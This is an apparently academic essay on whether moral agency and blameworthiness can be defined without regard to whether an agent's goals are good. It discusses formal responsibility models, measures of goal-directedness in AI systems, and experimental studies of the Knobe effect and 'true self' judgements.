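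No utility function fits Allais's choices between gambles if the outcomes are only amounts of money, but one does if an outcome can also include what a person turned down. Getting nothing after refusing a guaranteed $2,400 is then a different outcome from getting nothing when every option was risky. If we give the first outcome a much lower utility, Allais's choosers maximise expected utility. So the four conditions behind expected utility restrict behaviour only once we have decided what counts as an outcome.

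We therefore need another rule for deciding which utility functions to take seriously. We could allow only simple ones, or only those that help us understand what a thing does, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* concludes that whether something is an agent depends on which rule we choose.

### Rewriting a moral theory as a ranking

A utility function's form doesn't show whether its owner is moral, either. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking one of his own. Many people think he should keep it, although two broken promises are worse than one. This looks like a rule that nobody could follow by maximising anything. But we can give Abe a utility function that counts his own broken promises three times as heavily as other people's:

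*u* = −3 × (promises Abe breaks) − (promises others break)

Abe keeps his promise because keeping it gives −2 and breaking it gives −3. A bystander who counted all three promises equally would want him to break it.

Philosophers call this *consequentializing* a moral theory. Portmore's general method, in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), is to rank outcomes by whatever is relevant, under the theory, to whether an act is right. If the theory forbids lying, for example, outcomes that include a lie by the agent rank lowest. Portmore argues that the method works for any plausible theory, and Jamie Dreier agrees.

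Campbell Brown argues that some moral theories can't be rewritten as rankings of outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, a theory might hold that act A is morally better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. No transitive ranking can reproduce this. Brown also points to theories that allow dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. Normally at least one outcome has nothing ranked above it, so the rewritten theory would permit the act that leads to it. Dreier replies that a theory with such dilemmas isn't plausible.

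Even if Brown is right, a great many moral codes can be rewritten in this way, and so can immoral ones. If we change −3 to +3, Abe breaks promises whenever he can. The rewriting also loses the reasons behind the verdicts. One being might keep a promise because it owes it to someone, and another because its designers gave broken promises a low number. The two could have the same utility function, but only the first acts for a moral reason.

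### A formula for blame

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from a set of causal models, the probabilities an agent assigns to them, and the agent's utility function. A causal model is a list of variables with equations that describe how they affect one another. In the trolley problem, for example, one variable records whether someone pulls the lever, and two others record who dies.

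To compare the two nurses this way, suppose both believe there is an 80% chance that painkillers would stop a pain that would otherwise last all night, a 10% chance that the pain will stop by itself, and a 10% chance that it will last whatever they do. The probability that the pain will last all night is then 0.9 if the nurse withholds the painkillers and 0.1 if the nurse brings them.

The first step is to calculate how much an act *a* raises the probability of an outcome, compared with an alternative *a*′:

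δ = max(0, Pr(outcome if *a*) − Pr(outcome if *a*′))

For withholding the painkillers, δ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The second step allows for cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ for Tom's death is 1, but we don't usually blame Bob. Writing *c* for the cost of an act in this section's formulas, the degree of blameworthiness is

δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

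Whoever makes the judgement chooses *N*, which must be greater than the cost of any available act. The larger *N* is, the less the cost matters. If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest result.

Suppose for now that bringing painkillers is no burden to either nurse. The fraction is then 1, so a nurse who withholds them is blameworthy to degree 0.8, whatever the nurse wants. The utility function affects only what the nurse *intends*. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an act as intended if the agent had a choice and no alternative had a higher expected utility. Let the cruel nurse's utility be 10 if the pain lasts all night and 0 if it doesn't, and let the kind nurse's be the reverse.

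| | Kind nurse | Cruel nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of withholding | 1 | 9 |
| Expected utility of bringing | 9 | 1 |
| Blameworthiness for withholding | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Withholding intended? | No | Yes |

A kind nurse would hardly ever withhold painkillers, but might do so by accident on a busy night, in which case the act wouldn't be intended. To find out whether the cruel nurse also intends the *pain*, we ask what the nurse would do if the pain were the same with or without the painkillers. The nurse would then have no reason to prefer withholding them, so the pain is part of what the nurse is trying to bring about.

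This definition of intention has trouble with weakness of will. It implies that Wolf's professor Rose, who watches television when she thinks she ought to be grading papers, doesn't intend to watch it if her utilities represent what she thinks best. But the definition treats the nurses alike, since each intends whatever serves their goals. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep intention and blameworthiness as separate parts of moral responsibility because it isn't clear how to combine them.

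They also use "blameworthy" in an unusual way. Someone who diverts a trolley from five people towards one is blameworthy to degree 1 for the one death, though they accept that others might prefer the word "responsible". The outcome doesn't have to be bad. If Bob could have shot Tom and didn't, Bob is blameworthy to degree 1 for Tom being alive. People must therefore decide which outcomes are bad before they use the formula. As in Floridi and Sanders's definition, they apply this moral standard to what happened to Tom, not to what Bob wanted.

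### Whose costs count?

Including cost makes the formula depend more on the agent's goals, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure cost with the agent's own utility function. They pick out variables for the unpleasant aspects of an act, such as effort, danger or emotional upheaval, and calculate how much utility the agent would lose through them. This seems right for Bob, because his excuse is how much he would lose.

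But suppose the cruel nurse feels miserable when handing over painkillers, which lowers the nurse's utility by 6, while the kind nurse enjoys it, which raises that nurse's utility by 6. Their utility functions are still exact opposites. If *N* is 10, their degrees of blameworthiness for withholding the painkillers are:

Cruel nurse: 0.8 × (10 − 6)/10 = 0.32

Kind nurse: 0.8 × (10 − 0)/10 = 0.8

The kind nurse who forgets the painkillers gets a degree of blameworthiness more than twice that of the cruel nurse who withholds them on purpose. If the cruel nurse's misery were 9 instead of 6, that nurse's degree would fall to 0.08, because the more someone hates relieving pain, the less we could blame them for not doing it.

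Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't discuss a case like this, and they leave the choice of cost variables partly to the modeler, who could leave out the cruel nurse's misery. But their examples include emotional cost, so the modeler would need a reason from outside the formula to exclude this particular emotion. Selfishness causes the same problem with ordinary costs. A nurse who would rather rest for ten minutes than spare a patient a night of pain loses a lot of utility by getting up.

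The scale's arbitrary unit is also a problem. If we double all of a nurse's utilities, the cost of 6 becomes 12, and *N* has to become 20 to give the same degree of blame. We therefore can't use one value of *N* for everybody unless we can compare different people's utilities.

The best solution is probably to measure losses by a reasonable person's utility function. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner already allow something similar for beliefs. A doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug without reading the warnings may sincerely think it is safe, but we can use the probability of harm the doctor *should* have assigned. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are less hopeful about finding a reasonable person's utility function, because people will disagree about it.

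Still, people would probably agree that missing a chance to be cruel isn't much of a cost. If we set the cost of fetching painkillers at 1 for everyone and keep *N* at 10, both nurses are blameworthy to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. We have used a moral judgement to decide what counts as an excuse, but it is the same for both nurses and doesn't depend on whose goals are better.

### When the victim would have died anyway

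Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, use game theory instead. They hold that someone is responsible for an outcome if and only if:

- they chose autonomously;
- their conduct was a causal factor in the outcome;
- they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

The second condition uses the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which lawyers developed. Suppose three walkers lift a fallen tree off a jogger when any two of them could have done it. No single walker was necessary, but each was a necessary member of a sufficient pair, so each helped to cause the rescue.

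The third condition depends on what Braham and van Hees call an option's *avoidance potential*. We consider everything the other people might reasonably be expected to do, and count the cases in which the option would not make the agent a cause of the outcome. Suppose two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and Sniper 2 was certain to shoot, so there is only one case to consider. For Sniper 1, shooting had an avoidance potential of 0 and not shooting had an avoidance potential of 1, so Sniper 1 is responsible even though the victim would have died anyway.

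Braham and van Hees consider what the other people might do given their preferences, but they don't remove any of Sniper 1's options because Sniper 1 dislikes them. They therefore reject the excuse that someone who wants the victim dead that badly was never going to hold fire. This helps with the problem of a being whose fixed utility function settles every choice. On their account, an option can be open to an agent even if the agent's goals ensure that it will never take it. But they don't argue for this, and someone who thinks that such a being couldn't really have done otherwise will want an argument.

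Their first condition doesn't restrict an agent's goals either. A choice is autonomous if the agent consistently pursues its preferences, whatever they are. Goals can still matter indirectly, because what other people are likely to do may depend on what they expect the agent to want. For example, an accomplice might bring a gun only to someone who is keen to use it.

Whether an opportunity was reasonable depends on which alternatives are "eligible". A driver who gives up a car at gunpoint isn't responsible for the bank robbery in which the thief uses it, because we can't reasonably ask the driver to risk death. Braham and van Hees leave it to a separate moral theory to say which alternatives are eligible. This avoids the problem with the cruel nurse's misery, as long as the theory doesn't defer to the agent. But they suggest at one point that we shouldn't demand that committee members vote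 against their honest opinions if the members would consider it immoral. That is plausible for committees, but as a general rule it would excuse every sincere fanatic who thought it immoral to spare the victims.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) compares the two approaches and defines responsibility without a utility function. The definition requires that the agent caused the outcome and believed that another act would have made it less likely. If no other act would have, it is enough that the agent could have reduced their own chance of being a cause without making the outcome more likely.

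Beckers supports this with a case in which a bomb explodes if either of two switches is on. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that someone else will turn on the first switch, and turns on the second to guarantee an explosion. This raises its probability from 0.6 to 1. But the detonators are wired so that leaving the second switch off would activate an extra detonator if the first were on. The assassin therefore had a 60% chance of being a cause of the explosion by doing nothing, and only a 40% chance by turning the switch on. If responsibility requires failing to minimise the chance of being a cause, the assassin isn't responsible.

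| Definition | Two snipers, each sure the other will shoot | Assassin who turns on the second switch |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Neither is blameworthy | Blameworthy to degree 0.4, ignoring costs |
| Braham and van Hees, as Beckers formalises them | Both are responsible | Not responsible |
| Beckers | Both are responsible | Responsible |

Beckers gets the more believable answer in both cases. His definition gives the same answers whatever the agents want, and of the three it comes closest to full independence from their utility functions. But he achieves this partly by postponing the hard questions. He treats responsibility as weaker than blame, and says that a definition of blame would have to consider how good or bad the outcome was and how burdensome the alternatives would have been for the agent. The problem of whose burdens count would then return.

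### Detecting agents

Other researchers have tried to define agency without the moral part. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

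They illustrate this with a mouse on ice. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The mouse can go either way, but has a 25% chance of slipping in the opposite direction. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

Going right: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7

Going left: (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.3

A mouse that wants cheese goes right when the cheese is probably there. If the experimenters make the cheese 90% likely to be on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it goes left. A mouse that hated cheese would make the opposite choice both times, but it would adapt too, so both mice are agents. A mouse that didn't care about anything would have no reason to adapt. The definition therefore requires an agent to have goals, but not any particular ones.

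An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with* the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most AI systems trained by trial and error, which stop adapting when training ends.

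A nurse who would never lie, whatever the consequences, is a harder case. No change in the effects of lying would change what the nurse says, so judged only by those effects, the nurse seems no more of an agent than the rock. We can avoid this by counting "the nurse has told a lie" as an effect, as consequentializing does. The nurse's choice then responds to a change in effects, because the nurse would be willing to say the same words if a change in the facts made them true. The result of the test therefore depends on which variables we include.

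MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, compared with assuming that it acts at random. The assumed agent can be more or less competent, but is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice between two options, the score is

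average of log(predicted probability of the option chosen) − log(1/2)

Suppose another mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the score, with natural logarithms, is

(0.8 × log 0.8) + (0.2 × log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

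MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if we multiply the utility function by any nonzero number and add a constant. The multiplier can be negative, so *u* and 1 − *u* always give the same score. For example, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. Value-neutrality requires this symmetry. MacDermott and colleagues consider giving a negative score to systems that do worse than chance on a given function, but this would only show whether a system was pursuing the function or its opposite, not whether either was good.

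A system provably always scores 0 for a utility function it can't influence, which fits the earlier case of a being that cares only about what happened before it existed.

When we don't know what a system wants, we can try a range of utility functions and use the one that predicts its behaviour best. But if the range includes a function that rewards exactly what the system does, even a thermostat gets the highest possible score, so we have to limit the range. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition and argues that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because it only measures how well a formal model fits a system. This is a good reason to interpret scores carefully, but it doesn't show that all models are equally good, since we can predict the mouse much better by assuming that it wants cheese than by assuming that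 it wants to go left.

### Agents that take their goals as an input

The exchange test is easier to carry out on a system that accepts any goal we give it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. Two numbers describe its capability. The first is the most its success rate can fall short of the best possible agent's, and the second is how complex a goal can be before that limit no longer holds. In our terms, the rule belongs to *c* and the goal to *u*, and we can change either without changing the other. The definition limits how complex the goals can be but doesn't require them to be good.

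*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates what a model *can* do from how much of that ability it uses. The score compares the model's actual performance with random performance and with the performance to expect if it used its abilities fully:

(actual − random) / (full use − random)

If a model could stack blocks into a tower 20 centimetres high, would reach 8 by acting at random, and actually reaches 14, it scores (14 − 8)/(20 − 8) = 0.5. A person with the cruel nurse's skills might get a negative score when asked to relieve pain and a score near 1 when asked to cause it, which would be good evidence that the low score wasn't due to a lack of skill. We would need this kind of evidence to distinguish Gudmunsen's wily agent, which can respond to moral reasons but refuses to, from an agent that can't.

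But an agent can be able to relieve pain without understanding why anyone should. A machine that dispenses painkillers could have the same probabilities as the two nurses and the same utility function as the cruel nurse. If it withheld the painkillers, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would give it the same degree of blameworthiness as the cruel nurse, and by their definition it would also have acted intentionally. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the machine knows that pain matters. Braham and van Hees avoid this problem by assuming that the people they discuss can respond to reasons. Beckers, who wants a definition that works for current AI systems, assumes that a program controls whatever it does when it runs correctly. The formulas can be used to judge what an agent did, but someone has to decide separately whether it is a *moral* agent.

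We could try to extend Kenton and colleagues' test to moral reasons by changing whether an act hurts anyone and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. The kind nurse would stop doing something that began to hurt patients, and the cruel nurse would do it more often, so both would pass. The paperclip maximiser would carry on as before, so it would fail, although it may understand that the act has become wrong. Nelkin's creature that enjoys pleasing people would pass. The test would identify agents that care whether anyone is hurt, including those that want to cause pain, but an agent can care about this without understanding anything about morality.

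## Do people judge agency by whether goals are good?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for whether someone intended an effect doesn't take into account whether the effect was good, but most people seem to. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman who approves a new plan. In the first, the chairman knows the plan will raise profits and harm the environment, and he says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money. The plan goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. In the second, the plan helps the environment and the chairman cares just as little, but only 23% of readers said he helped it intentionally.

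In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave each person in a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany one of the two stories. They also asked how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, on a scale from 1 (none) to 6.

| | Harm version | Help version |
|---|---|---|
| Said the chairman did it intentionally | 90.5% | 7.5% |
| Average blame or praise | 5.18 | 2.44 |
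| Average among those who said "intentionally" | 5.34 | 3.90 |
| Average among those who said "not intentionally" | 3.70 | 2.32 |

The gap of 83 percentage points is wider than in nearly all earlier studies. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* lists two other successful replications. But the effect may not be universal. It didn't appear with any of the stories that researchers gave to 416 Iranian university students, although only 26 students read each story.

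In Germany, the gap was about 20 points smaller for first-generation immigrants than for natives and about 11 points larger for managers than for other people. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude that there is almost certainly no single explanation of the effect. This goes a little too far, because one explanation could be right for everybody if some people mind pollution more than others.

### What the chairman wants

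The chairman has the same goals in both stories. He gives the environment no weight, much as the paperclip maximiser gives no weight to injuries. People's answers change even though *c* and *u* stay the same and the stories differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad. People see *more* intention when the effect is harmful, so they aren't excusing anyone for having bad goals.

Kirfel and Phillips (2022) distinguish explanations that apply only to judgements of intention from general ones that cover many kinds of judgement. One explanation of the first kind is that people see the harm as a drawback the chairman accepts in return for profit. Similarly, someone buying a coat pays for it intentionally but may not intentionally collect the loyalty points that come with it. However, the chairman doesn't care about the harm, so it is a drawback only by the reader's standards, and the explanation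 still depends on moral judgement.

Knobe later explained these judgments by suggesting that people compare the chairman's attitude with the one he ought to have. Suppose we rate attitudes from −5 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). The chairman is at 0 in both stories. If readers think he should be at −3 towards harming the environment, he is more willing to harm it than he should be, so they call the harm intentional. If they think he should be at 2 towards helping it, he is less willing to help than he should be, so they don't call the help intentional.

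On this explanation, a moral standard is part of the everyday concept of intention, but it does not affect whether our two nurses act intentionally. The cruel nurse's attitude towards the patient's pain and the kind nurse's attitude towards the patient's relief are both at 5. This is higher than any attitude we could expect of them, so both get what they want intentionally. The standard matters only for agents that are indifferent or half-hearted about an effect. The paperclip maximiser would therefore injure people intentionally but never help them intentionally, and in either case it would make paperclips intentionally. A definition that requires a moral agent to be *able* to act intentionally would therefore include both nurses and the paperclip maximiser.

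### Anger and sympathy

Other experiments vary the motive itself. In *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003) gave 189 Yale students short stories about good and bad acts. In stories like these, Jack smashes the window of a car parked too close to his, or gives a homeless man his only jacket on a freezing day, either calmly and deliberately or out of uncontrollable anger or sympathy. The students blamed people less for impulsive bad acts than for deliberate ones, but praised impulsive and deliberate good acts about equally.

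This roughly matches Wolf's asymmetry between praise and blame. It also looks like a clear departure from value-neutrality, since losing control reduces blame but not praise.

Pizarro and colleagues suggest an explanation in which people judge good and bad acts by the same rule. On this account, people give less blame or praise when they think the agent rejects the impulse behind the act, and they assume, unless told otherwise, that agents reject their bad impulses and welcome their good ones. In a second experiment, 47 students gave less praise to agents who acted on a good impulse but would rather not have had it.

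In a third experiment, 37 students rated how much each agent wanted to have the impulse, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 6.8 for good acts and 4.8 for impulsive bad ones. This fits the explanation, since the students were much less sure that agents welcomed bad impulses than good ones. But 4.8 is close to the scale's midpoint of 5, so they didn't clearly think that agents rejected their bad impulses.

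If the explanation is right, people apply a neutral rule but fill in missing facts by assuming the best of others. That may be a sensible guess about most people, but the cruel nurse has no wish to be kinder, and once we know that, the nurse has no excuse under the rule.

### The self deep down

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argue in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* that people believe everyone has a "true self", the person they really are deep down, and that this self is good. On this view, bad impulses seem to come from outside the person, so we blame the person less for acting on them.

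Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe had already found evidence of this belief in studies of 130 and 201 people. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the studies with 803 Americans. Participants read about people whose behaviour had changed, such as someone whose drinking had got better or worse, and rated how true each person was being to their deepest self after the change. On a nine-point scale, ratings averaged 6.81 for changes for the better, 5.74 for neutral changes, and 5.23 for changes for the worse.

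There were exceptions. When participants had to choose where a change came from, 59% attributed a boss's change for the worse to the boss's true self, but only 44% attributed a change for the better to it. Perhaps people make less generous assumptions about bosses.

What counts as good also depended on who was judging. The researchers described some changes that liberals would tend to approve of, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality, and others that conservatives would tend to approve of, such as an atheist becoming religious. Participants then rated how far each change came from the person's true self:

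| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

If these beliefs affect who counts as responsible, M(*c*, *u*) also needs a variable for the observer's values, much as Floridi and Sanders's definition needed one for the observer's level of abstraction.

Newman and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about the true self explain why acting on impulse reduces blame more than praise. They gave 327 adults stories from Pizarro's research and found a similar pattern. On a nine-point scale, acting on impulse lowered blame from 7.93 to 7.24 and praise only from 6.96 to 6.66, and the drop in praise wasn't statistically significant. Ratings of whether the act reflected the agent's true self helped explain the pattern, but ratings of whether the agent wanted the impulse did not.

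This is modest evidence. The difference between the two drops was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Participants also rated the true self after assigning blame or praise, so they may have adjusted their view of the person to fit the blame or praise they had given.

A better reason to doubt that people apply a neutral rule comes from an earlier experiment that Newman and colleagues describe. In one version, a man called Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to discriminate and acts on the feeling. In the other, loosely based on Huck Finn, Jim believes in discrimination but sometimes feels drawn to treat people equally. People tended to say that the first Jim doesn't value discrimination and that the second does value equality, even though they were told in both versions that he wishes he could be rid of the feeling. The difference therefore can't come from their own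 assumptions about whether he rejects it.

Judgements about weakness of will show a similar pattern. Newman and colleagues asked 139 adults about John, who goes against his own decision about whether to kill or steal for money. When John had decided to stop but did it again, participants rated the claim that he showed weakness of will 5.73 out of 9 on average. When he had decided to continue but didn't, the average was 2.74. Participants saw going against his own decision as weakness mainly when the decision was a good one.

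These results matter for definitions based on attributability. Even if such a definition is neutral between good and bad goals, people who assume that cruelty is never fully a person's own will hold cruel people less responsible than kind ones when they apply it. The same risk arose for theories of autonomy.

The assumption has limits, though. An average of 5.23 is still slightly above the middle of the scale, and participants rated the impulsive wrongdoers' blame at 7.24 out of 9. They were only a little more lenient with people who had lost control than with people who hadn't.

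### JoJo's readers

Wolf doubted that JoJo, the dictator's son, is responsible for his cruelty. Faraci and Shoemaker gave 90 students at Bowling Green State University one of three versions of his story, with 30 students per version, and asked them to rate how blameworthy he was from 1 to 7.

| Version of JoJo | Average blame |
|---|---|
| A cruel dictator, with nothing about his childhood | 5.8 |
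| Raised by his cruel father in a country cut off from the world | 4.77 |
| The same, but spends a year abroad at 21 and sees rulers treat people with respect | 4.93 |

Students blamed him less because of his upbringing, but none of those who read the second version, which is close to Wolf's own, thought he was blameless. So most of them didn't share Wolf's intuition.

Faraci and Shoemaker expected JoJo to get more blame the more he knew about other ways to live, but the year abroad made no significant difference. A supporter of Wolf could say that JoJo is unable to see what is wrong with torture, even after meeting decent rulers. Faraci and Shoemaker reply that not knowing something is different from being unable to know it. They suggest that the students thought JoJo should have worked it out, but made allowances for how hard this would be. They also admit that their sample may have been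 too small to detect an effect of the year abroad.

In *Huck vs. Jojo*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2015) later compared blame for JoJo with praise for someone like Huck, who was also raised with bad values but does the right thing. Many philosophers had assumed that a morally deprived childhood excuses people, and that whatever reduces blame must also reduce praise. Faraci and Shoemaker concluded that both claims need qualifying. An Oxford University Press post about the research (2015) reports that people thought JoJo's act expressed who he was less than Huck's did, and that the more they thought an act expressed the person, the more responsible they held that person.

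A less value-laden explanation is also possible. Daigle and Demaree-Cotton describe a dispute over whether we excuse people because they lack moral competence or because an act doesn't come from their deep self. Huck and JoJo have similar childhoods, which seems to favour the deep-self account. But Huck responds to Jim's friendship, which a reader could take as evidence that he has an ability JoJo lacks. On that reading, people are judging *c* and inferring it from what each person does.

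### Bias or part of the concept?

Philosophers disagree about whether people who call the chairman's harm intentional, but not his help, are making a mistake. Some think the everyday concept of intention is morally neutral and that wanting to blame the chairman distorts how people apply it. Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of how the concept works. Others think people make further assumptions about the chairman's state of mind, which would explain their answers even if they are making no mistake and the concept is morally neutral.

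The German study gives the first view some support. Participants rated how much blame the chairman deserved before they said whether he had acted intentionally. Someone who has just given him 6 out of 6 may feel that answering "no" would excuse him. Each person also saw only one version, so nobody had to notice that the chairman's attitude was the same in both. But neither fact proves that the answers were mistakes. A more informative test would be to show people both versions and ask whether they want to give different answers.

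The size of the effect doesn't settle the dispute either, because even a large effect could be a shared error. In some optical illusions, nearly everyone sees one of two equal lines as longer, but this doesn't show that "longer" has a special meaning there.

If people have a neutral concept of agency and moral judgement only biases how they apply it, a goal-independent definition of moral agency can use that concept as it is. We would only have to correct for that bias.

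If moral judgement is part of the concept of intentional action, a definition that uses "intentionally" in a neutral sense departs from ordinary usage. The change would be small, since it would mainly apply to side effects that an agent foresees and doesn't care about. We could also avoid the disputed word and say that the chairman *knowingly* harmed the environment in one story and *knowingly* helped it in the other.

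If by "responsible" people mean that an act came from a true self they presume to be good, a value-neutral definition requires a larger revision, because it changes what the word means. A good reason to accept the change is that without it, a liberal and a conservative who agreed on every fact about a man's mind could disagree about how responsible he was, just because they disagreed about whether his goals were good.

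### Judging agents as well as acts

In most of these experiments, participants judged particular acts, not whether someone is a moral agent at all. People can give different amounts of blame and praise to beings they regard as equally capable of either. In four experiments with 1,617 participants, Tan, Anderson and Basu found that a difference in scale between two people's similar acts affected judgements of their responsibility more when the acts were moral than when they were immoral. Doubling a donation, for example, would make more difference than doubling a theft, but this would not imply that donors and thieves are different kinds of agent.

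Research on how people perceive minds comes closer to the question of status. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare characters such as a baby, a dog, a robot and God. They found that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency (which includes self-control and planning) and experience (which includes feeling pain and pleasure). More recent studies have found three dimensions, roughly body, heart and mind. In *A question of perspective*, Bögemann, Harris and Nestler (2025) argue that both results can be right if we separate differences between the beings that people judge from differences between the people judging them.

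People seem able to think of a being as capable of planning without thinking that it feels much. But Gray, Gray and Wegner compared different kinds of being, not beings of the same kind with good and bad goals. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti used experiments based on Knobe's to study how people ascribe intentions, blame and praise to groups. They concluded that people intuitively treat groups as responsible agents. This is some evidence about how people ordinarily think of corporations, whose agency is disputed.

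A more direct experiment would describe two machines with the same abilities and opposite goals, one built to relieve pain and the other to cause it. Each participant would read about one machine and say whether it could understand that causing pain is wrong and whether it could deserve blame for anything. If people gave different answers for the two machines, their concept of moral agency would not be value-neutral.

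Half of the students who knew nothing about JoJo's childhood gave him the maximum blame rating of 7, which suggests that people wouldn't excuse the cruel machine just for being cruel. But these results for humans may not apply to machines. Someone who believes that every human is good deep down may not think a machine has a true self at all, and would then have less reason to see its cruelty as a departure from what it really is.
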